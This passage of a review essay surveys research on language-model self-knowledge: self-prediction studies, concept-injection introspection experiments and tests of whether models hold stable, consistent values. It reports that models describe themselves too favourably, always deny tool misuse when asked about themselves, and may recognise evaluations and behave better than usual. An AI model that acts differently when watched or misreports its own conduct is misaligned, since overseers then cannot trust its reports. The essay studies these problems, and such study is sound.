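| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 (AI agents in general) |

Given only a description, models could barely predict their own behaviour. More information improved their predictions, but it improved the controls as well. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so asking about the model itself appears to have added nothing. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves fitted the target model better, at +0.35, than its own predictions did. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which involved no questions to the target model.

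All this would be unsurprising if models behaved so alike that there was nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was with

individual share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the individual share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for general ability, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies.

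The failure to predict general ability therefore means little. The agent evaluations left much more to predict, but the model saw only the opening of a long interaction, and the rest is hard for anyone to forecast. Demographic bias is probably the fairest test, because models differed a lot from one another and the model could see everything relevant. On that test, questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

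After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated with its behaviour at +0.12. This small correlation may reflect some self-knowledge, or the model may just read the questions differently from the other models.

Models did describe themselves more favorably than they described AI agents in general. They gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower on the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, and higher rates on general ability, where a high rate is good. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves slightly less weight than the ones they had planned. Still, the pattern fits the view that training rewards shape self-description, since developers have good reason to reward a chatbot for saying it would never misuse a tool. In the evaluation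 of such misuse, models always denied it when a question named a particular model, whichever model it was. Their answers were more varied and more accurate when the question was about AI agents in general.

The frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than the small ones, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Some models may also have recognised the evaluations and behaved better than usual. If so, a model's self-report could be right about ordinary use but look wrong in the test, and none of the controls would detect this.

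### Where models do predict themselves

Earlier experiments had found stronger evidence that self-descriptions depend on the model's own states. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the first word or the second character. A model predicted its own replies better than a second model did after training on records of them. When the researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old, although that training included no new predictions. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked.

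These findings conflict less with Blandfort and Pawar's than they appear to. To predict the first word of a reply, a model can begin to compute the reply and read off the answer. It can't do this for a rate across many situations because, as Blandfort and Pawar put it, such a rate isn't represented in any single pass through the model. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved on the kind of question used in training but improved little on other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour, which can make the self-description a model has learned inaccurate. For example, a model that gives way 40% of the time might learn to say so, but give way only 25% of the time after training.

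Training had just given the risky models one strong tendency. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite later work suggesting that a single direction in the activations can account for this kind of self-description. If the same direction makes the model more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risky", the description does depend on the state that produces the choices. This dependence is rather shallow, but it meets the definition of introspection used here.

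*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their example, a model that concludes its temperature must be high because its text is wild is not introspecting, since another reader could draw the same conclusion. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* also fail this standard, since asking them about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking them about themselves.

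When a model is asked how it would behave, its answer is mostly a prediction about AI assistants in general, biased in the model's favour. The exceptions are narrow, so a model's claim that it would never do something is not a good reason to believe it won't.

### Putting a thought into a model

Testing reports about current states is harder, because normally nobody knows what state the model is in. Lindsey solved this problem by creating the state, using a method called concept injection.

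1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a direction that roughly represents dust.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. Add the direction to the activations from just before that question until the end of the reply.

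Steering a model towards dust makes it talk about dust, so its use of the word doesn't show that it has noticed the steering. A model that writes "I am thinking about" and is then steered towards "love" will complete the sentence correctly without having recognised anything. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, then named it correctly, in a coherent reply. To report the thought before mentioning the concept, the model apparently has to register that something is unusual.

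Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and then said that the ocean was calm. In another, with "amphitheaters", it began to deny detecting a thought and changed its answer only after the word appeared in its sentence. Reading one's own output in this way isn't introspection. When the injection was too strong, the model seemed to lose track of what it was, and after one injection of "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

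Even when the model correctly identifies an injected thought, researchers can check only whether it detected the injection and named the right concept. They can't check the rest of its report, such as its description of one injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be embellishments.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign of introspection.

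Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the confabulations in ordinary conversations. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When they injected the direction representing "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, but was still wrong about where the word came from, because the researchers had written it.

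### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting a thought on 54% of trials and Llama on 32%. Neither reported one when there was no injection. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The remaining wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant, common things.

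Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying it, then supply a likely answer. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave plausible reasons for choosing stockings. Two further experiments support this conclusion. In one, they put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, for example replacing "Ok." with "Bread." This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped steering before the reply began, and correct naming dropped sharply. Much of the apparent recognition must therefore have come from the injection still making the word more likely as the model wrote.

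So a single reply can be part introspection and part confabulation. When a model says "I detect a thought about apples", the claim to detect a thought may depend on the model's state while the named topic does not, and readers can't tell this from the wording.

### Signals that the reply denies

Models also make the opposite error, denying an injection that did occur. A technique called the logit lens applies a model's final word-choosing step to its activations at earlier layers, which shows which word is most likely at each stage. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials with no injection. The late layers then pushed the odds back down.

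*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after injections earlier in the conversation. The model detected 0.3% of the injections with an ordinary prompt and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in an AI. False positives rose by only 0.6%.

It isn't clear that the model used this information. According to a blog post on the study, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague, wrong and even poetic prompts about resonance and echoes moved the odds by similar amounts. Any encouraging text may make "yes" a more acceptable answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had only become more agreeable would also have said yes when nothing was there.

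Kulveit also measured how much information the model's choice of concept gave about which of nine concepts had been injected. The figure rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the informative prompt. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), so the model had some information about the injected concept, but far less than it needed to identify it every time. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who reply that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it after steering.

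Post-training may teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn this denial when they learn to refuse, so in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* they removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. It also named the right concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

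They found features inside the model that produce "No" by default, and other features that respond to the injection by suppressing the first group. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known answers switched off a default refusal.

But post-training also seems to create the ability. Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues then tested successive versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after a stage of training on pairs of replies, one better than the other. In smaller training runs, pairs from any single subject produced the ability to some extent. Since none of this training was about injected thoughts, the ability looks like a by-product.

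These results suggest that the Lisbon chatbot's statement that it has no preferences needs evidence just as its fondness for Porto does, though people tend to believe the disclaimer and treat the fondness as a slip. Gemma's denials were often false, and they became rarer once the researchers weakened a habit it had learned in training.

### Does an injection just push the answer towards "yes"?

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post on tests of 14 open models, argues that injecting a concept disturbs the model and lowers its probability of answering "no", whatever the question. Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and Claude did not say yes more often. The post objects that counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes" that is too small to change the answer.

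The reason is in how a model turns its scores into probabilities. If *d* is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and those are the only possible answers, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

Suppose *d* is −9 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −5 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", and an injection adds 4 to both. The probability of calling the Earth flat rises from 0.01% to 0.7%, a change that few experiments would detect, while the probability of reporting a thought rises from 0.7% to 27%, which looks like the model's success rate at detecting injections.

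In the post's direct comparison of the scores, the injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts and to the factual questions by about the same amount on average, but the models differed widely. In some, the answer about injected thoughts moved much further towards "yes", and in others the factual answers did. The models also said yes about as readily when the question named a concept that the researchers had not injected. Results were mixed for a reversed question, "Was this a control trial?" Qwen3-235B moved towards "no", as a model that had noticed the injection should, but it also moved towards "no" on whether the Earth is round.

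The same arithmetic applies to Macar and colleagues' finding that removing the model's refusals raised detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0.5% to 7.3%. The figures would be almost exactly the same if each injection always added about 3.1 to the log-odds of the model reporting one, and removing refusals only made such reports more likely whether or not there was an injection. Their rates are averages over many concepts, so this is only a rough check, but it means the increase alone can't show that the model became better at telling injections from normal processing.

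They do have evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that detection depends on a single direction meaning "yes". If it did, an injection and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both did so 23.3% of the time. This rules out the simplest version but not the blog post's, in which any large disturbance makes the model less certain.

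Lederman and Mahowald's controls are stronger evidence against that version. On plain factual questions, injections made "yes" less likely in both of their models. But when the question resembled the original, Qwen at one setting agreed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The question about its own injected thoughts got clearly more yeses than any of these only at some layers. The question format therefore creates a bias towards "yes" that accounts for a large part of the effect, and a smaller part remains after the controls.

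Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even this remainder is introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input text, so the models may be detecting anomalies of any kind. They also re-examined an experiment in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well.

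Some other results are hard to explain by general anomaly detection. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, a model never reported an injection when there had been none, even when its earlier reply was an inexplicable "Bread." Lindsey found that models could copy out a sentence correctly while reporting a thought injected as they read it, so they were not mistaking the thought for text. The results may disagree because the experiments used different models and different oddities. Even if Singh and colleagues are right, a report that something is unusual can still depend on the model's state, though it wouldn't be a report about an injected *thought*.

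### The same injection without the chat format

Macar and colleagues also varied the chat template, the markers that distinguish the user's words from the model's. With the standard template, Gemma detected some injections and raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed the template, swapped the user and model roles, or removed the roles, Gemma detected fewer injections but still raised no false alarms.

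Then they recast the exchange as a conversation between Alice, a researcher, and Bob, an AI. In another version, they asked the model for a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state. In both cases the model confabulated, describing injected thoughts when nobody had injected any.

The parameters were the same throughout, but only the Assistant's report depended on what the researchers had done. A reader who saw only Bob's report might find it just as convincing. The persona view predicts this, since a story in which an AI examines its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something. Such reports are a problem for anyone who relies on self-reports, because ordinary conversations often contain story-like framing. The therapy sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini cast the models as clients, and steering a model away from the Assistant was enough to make it claim a human biography.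 Before trusting a self-report, a researcher needs to know how often the model makes the same report, in the same format, when the state is absent, and nobody has measured this for most of what chatbots say about themselves.

### A year of mixed results

In *LLM Introspection*, written for Eleos AI, Shiller (2026) reviewed the first year of work on concept injection and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested how far explanations other than introspection could account for the results, and examined how models' trained denials of mental states affect their accuracy. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors generally undermine the case for introspection.

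Shiller's argument depends partly on the burden of proof. It holds that we shouldn't assume current training produces introspection, so simpler explanations should be preferred by default if they cover most of the evidence. The review is the broadest check so far, so it is hard to treat Lindsey's 20% result as an established ability of language models in general. It doesn't refute the result for Claude, because outside researchers can't run injection experiments on Claude. Shiller accepts that outside researchers can't access the most plausible candidates for introspection, and says that those with access now have to show that their models are different.

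The evidence suggests that, under artificial conditions, some models' reports of a change in their current internal state depend partly on that change. But the models often invent details about what changed, and their denials that anything changed are also unreliable. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's everyday remarks about its moods or tastes depend on anything they describe. To test the Lisbon chatbot's stated liking for Porto, researchers would first need to find a state that makes it favour Porto when it has a choice, then change that state and see whether the remark also changes.

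## Whether language models have stable values

If the Lisbon chatbot's liking for Porto reflects a preference, the chatbot should choose Porto when a user offers it both cities, and keep choosing it when the wording or the task changes. Its ranking of honesty above kindness should be equally consistent. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model, by giving it many choices and checking whether one fixed ranking could have produced all its answers.

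### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that a language model could have stable values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to say which event it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers repeated each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

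To turn the answers into a ranking, they used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human judgements. It gives each outcome an average value, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*. On any one question, the value of each outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with that centre and spread, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

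P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*_x − *μ*_y) / √(*σ*_x² + *σ*_y²))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. Suppose a kayak has *μ* = 1.0 and *σ* = 0.6, and a horse has *μ* = 0.4 and *σ* = 0.8. The averages differ by 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the language model should choose the kayak Φ(0.6), or about 73%, of the time.

An occasional choice of the horse is therefore consistent with stable values. But no set of averages could make a model usually choose the kayak over the horse, the horse over $10 and $10 over the kayak, so a cycle like this would be evidence against stable values. The researchers measured how often choices among three random outcomes formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

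Larger models also had firmer preferences, and the Thurstonian formula predicted their choices better. The researchers could read the values the formula assigned fairly accurately from large models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had valued most more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

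The researchers also address the worry that choices follow the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. But it took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. The researchers infer that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the two orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and the formula then predicts other choices much better. Another possibility is that the habit of picking A takes over when a preference is weak, but on either explanation the model has some preferences strong enough to override the habit.

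The values barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long programming log before the questions. They therefore treated the values as lasting properties of each model and used them to calculate exchange rates. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

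The test for cycles is easier to pass than it sounds. A random group of three might contain an asteroid impact, a kayak and $10, which are easy to rank consistently. A model could pass nearly every time and still contradict itself when options are close in value.

### Making one option better, step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked at choices between closely matched options. They point out that philosophers have long regarded fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices as too easy a test, and that a better one is whether the values carry over to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

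They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a seven-step ladder by writing three worse and three better versions that changed a single feature. A ladder about a recession might run from the deepest recession at step 1 to the mildest at step 7. People revised 35 of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was better than the one below. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

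The researchers compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, at temperature 0. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The paper gives these two examples.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
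| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The next table shows the share of curves that passed, for models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
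| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 failed on most curves, yet it chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 99% of the time when it compared them directly. So it could identify the better version but still choose it less often than the worse one when each was compared with the same third statement. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, which does not fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

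Chance alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's score of 41.3%, because setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in its answers. Without that setting, chance could lower a model's score, because even a tiny dip makes a curve fail this test. With 20 answers at each step, a single answer moves the win rate by 5 percentage points. If a model's true win rates exactly matched the passing curve above and each answer were an independent random draw, more than half of the measured curves would contain a dip, so a perfectly coherent model would score below 50%.

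Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection and also measured how closely each curve followed a pattern that moves in only one direction. On average, such a pattern accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. They conclude that models respond to the steps but don't put them in a fully consistent order. The close fit also suggests that many of the dips are small. For example, the base version of GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1% of curves, although its curves fitted a one-directional pattern about as well as any model's did. The researchers had read its preferences from its token probabilities, where a dip of a fraction of a percent is enough to fail.

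The test can also be too lenient. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the comparison statement has a flat curve, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves on average, and a statistical test found a clear trend in fewer of its curves than in any other model's. A flat curve isn't incoherent, but it barely tests the ordering, so Opus's 80.1% is weak evidence that it has the most coherent values.

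The pass rates are therefore a poor measure of a model's overall coherence. They do show that contradictions occur among near neighbours, which random groups of three seldom include.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the choices the same and changed the deployment context. They told a model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or gave it no task. The model then reasoned briefly within that context and chose A or B. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices.

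In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual: democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, which made 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The researchers also tested smaller changes on Llama 3.3 70B, whose choices also differed between contexts in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, no more than chance.

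A second experiment repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom and saving lives stayed above receiving money. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes about animals and human life did so most often.

The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more than the ranking did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates in five contexts by dividing the value of one outcome by the value of another, then compared the largest rate with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. For example, suppose averting a death is worth 2 units in every context, while receiving $1 million is worth 1 unit in a news article and 0.4 in a Reddit post. The exchange rate rises from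 2 to 5, a 2.5-fold change, although averting the death ranks higher in both contexts.

Some of the 2.47 must be noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. The researchers measured the effects of paraphrasing and temperature on the country rankings, so those controls don't show how much of the 2.47 is noise. But the result should make people cautious about figures such as ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated those rates from curves in which value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest change in values can change a rate greatly. For example, if the curves for two countries have the same slope, halving the gap between them turns a rate of 10 into √10, or about 3.2.

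Some sensitivity to context is reasonable, and a forced choice about vibes has no right answer. Inconsistency is harder to excuse on factual questions, because life expectancy doesn't depend on who is reading. Choices on the two factual traits still differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, though the balance between richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places on average, compared with 1.9 places for matters of taste.

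Inconsistency in how a model weighs lives is also harder to excuse. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other contexts. Different contexts may call for different arguments, but it is hard to see why they should change the answer to that question. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. With so few models this is only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that more capable models have values that depend less on the task.

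Choices made without a task also differed from the rest, more than those made in any other context except the Reddit post. Earlier studies, including *Utility Engineering*, mostly measured preferences without giving the model a task, so their rankings may not reliably predict what a model prefers while working on one. Eleos AI's report of inconsistent preferences in Claude Mythos Preview fits these findings, as does that model's system card, which Trhlik and colleagues cite for preferences that changed with who was asking and how.

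### Asking again and asking differently

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper presented at the EMNLP conference, Du, Sun and colleagues asked four small models the same questions about values ten times. Some questions came from a psychological questionnaire, in which the model rates on a six-point scale how much it resembles a described person. Others were choices between two actions that favour different values. The table shows how often a model changed its answer at least once.

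| Model | Questionnaire | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B looks very unstable when it answers on a six-point scale and perfectly stable when it chooses between two actions. Part of the difference comes from the scale, which registers small shifts such as 4 to 5, while a choice between two actions changes only if the answer reverses. Counting any change in ten attempts as instability is also a strict test. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will still give a different one at least once on about 65% of questions, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

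Asking the same question repeatedly can also make a model look more stable than it is. Mistral never changed its answer to an identical questionnaire question, but after small changes to the questions, its answers matched the originals only about 21% of the time. Llama tended to choose the second option in the scenarios, so swapping the two options changed its choice of action in about two-thirds of them. These models have seven to nine billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones behind the major chatbots. Larger models seem to answer more consistently when questions are reworded, judging by Mazeika and colleagues' checks on GPT-4o and Trhlik and colleagues' 10% figure.

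Much newer models still give inconsistent answers when the form of the question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's tastes, then asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most this person would pay for an item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person had no preference between them.

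The answers should be consistent. If a person would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both cost $180, then the second room's price should have to rise by $60 to make the two equally attractive. The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. For Opus 4.8, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 85% of 48 comparisons, and for GPT-5.5 in 83%. Most disagreements were only about how much more one item was worth, but in 12.5% of the comparisons for Opus 4.8 and 2.1% for GPT-5.5, the two methods clearly favoured different items.

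Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of dollar values that came closest to all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The models were judging somebody else's tastes, so these results don't measure the models' own values. But the contradictions were between averages, so more repetitions won't necessarily make a model's answers converge on one ranking.

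### Reasons that don't match the choice

A model can choose consistently and still misdescribe its priorities. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examined consistency and self-description separately by asking models to choose between options with four qualities, each rated low, medium or high. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). The model chose a drug and named one quality as the most important to its choice.

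The researchers used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight a model gave to each quality, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. To make a prediction, they multiplied each quality's weight by the difference between the options on that quality and added the results. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The probability of choosing A is then 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, so the predicted choice is drug B, mainly because it is safer.

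Across four families of models, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices. But the quality a model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time. In some of these mismatches, two qualities mattered almost equally. When one quality clearly dominated, the mismatch rate fell to 11%.

Because the formula is only an estimate, the researchers also changed the problems to test whether it explained the model's choices better than the model did. They used 314 cases in which the model had named one quality and the formula had identified another. Removing the quality identified by the formula changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the quality the model had named. The formula was evidently a better guide than the model's own explanation, though the stated reasons were still somewhat informative.

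These were technical choices about drugs, public policy and software, with no built-in moral conflict. Freedman and Toni cite two 2025 studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, that address values more directly by examining gaps between what models say they value and what they choose.

### Separating systematic from random error

A model that gives way to random variation needs a different remedy from one that reliably does the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish the two with a standard formula:

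error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is A. A model that always answers B has bias but no variance. Another model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the two coordinates are the shares of A and B, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4) and the correct answer is (1, 0), so its squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from the average is 0.32 for an answer of A and 0.72 for an answer of B, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Variance makes up 60% of this model's total error of 0.80.

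The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This share was smaller in larger models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Allowing more reasoning overall slightly reduced the share for most models, which fits the better ladder results with reasoning switched on. Variance was highest when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question.

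Separating a model's errors into bias and variance has limited use for studying values, because measuring bias requires a correct answer, and nobody can supply one for a conflict between honesty and kindness. Variance can still be measured, and when Hägele and colleagues asked models open questions about AI safety, the answers varied more as the reasoning grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. But the measure compares the content of whole texts, so some of the variation may come from different arguments for the same position.

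Averaging repeated answers is a rough substitute for having a correct answer. Random variation shrinks as the number of repetitions grows, leaving the systematic variation. Much of the variation that Du and colleagues recorded on identical questions is random, but the contradictions between Ford and colleagues' two kinds of question are systematic, as are the shifts between news articles and vlogs. Averaging also helps to explain why *Utility Engineering* found such orderly values. Its rankings average many answers, with the options presented in both orders, while a user who asks once gets one answer and sees the options in only one order.

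### People are inconsistent too

Ford and colleagues point out that people also contradict themselves about what they would pay, depending on how the question is framed. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's choices can form cycles. Later research found that these cycles occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that clear cases are rare once researchers allow for random variation. The ladders put nearly equal options side by side, so they test models on the kind of choice where people also contradict themselves.

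The fair question is therefore whether models are less consistent than people, which requires asking both the same questions. Ajayi, Trhlik and Ford and their colleagues tested only models. People might well fail some ladders, but it seems unlikely that many would value a hotel room very differently depending on which of two questions came first, and repeat the inconsistency 15 times.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They found that a model's answers swing from one query to the next but stay around a stable centre. For 11 of the 21 models they present in detail, the spread was smaller than in any national group. This comparison makes the models look more consistent because it sets the variation within one model against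 the variation among thousands of people. Their main example of swinging answers is also weak evidence about values, since it comes from a test of guessing which emoji belongs to a tweet. The stable centre agrees well with the broad ranking that Trhlik and colleagues found in every context.

### What each explanation predicts

On the persona view, values belong to characters, so a new context should bring a whole set of preferences with it, and the changes should be orderly and recur whenever the context does. Trhlik and colleagues found something like this. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured poorer countries more in a vlog and richer ones more when it had no task. In a more extreme case, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The values it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation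 of 0.98, while those it expressed as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, so one set of parameters can evidently support several sets of values.

But those prompts named a character, unlike a request for a news article. A model might keep the same preferences and change only its guess about what the reader expects. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish this from a change in preferences. Researchers might be able to tell by measuring whether Gilg and colleagues' preference direction ranks the same options differently in a vlog and a news article before the model starts to write.

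If conflicting rewards or rules are responsible, contradictions should cluster where two rules conflict and be rare elsewhere. The ladder results hint at this. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of curves about life and species (four ladders), but only 43% of those about religion (one ladder) and 39% of those about personal freedom (three ladders). Ajayi and colleagues attribute the difference to disagreement in the training text, which would affect a base model too. With so few ladders, a few badly written steps could also account for the gap. A better test would give a single model the requests from the stress test of model specifications, in several wordings and contexts.

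The view that separate mechanisms produce the answers predicts less consistency. If one computation estimates a price and another compares two offers, their answers should disagree in ways that depend on the form of the question, with no character or rule connecting them. Ford and colleagues' results fit this view best, and the mismatch between choices and stated reasons also fits. But the answers can't be completely unrelated, because cycles stay below 1% and the ranking of 50 outcomes is nearly constant across five contexts. The computations must share something that keeps nuclear war near the bottom of the ranking, even if it doesn't determine the price of a hotel room.

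## Why the causes have not been established

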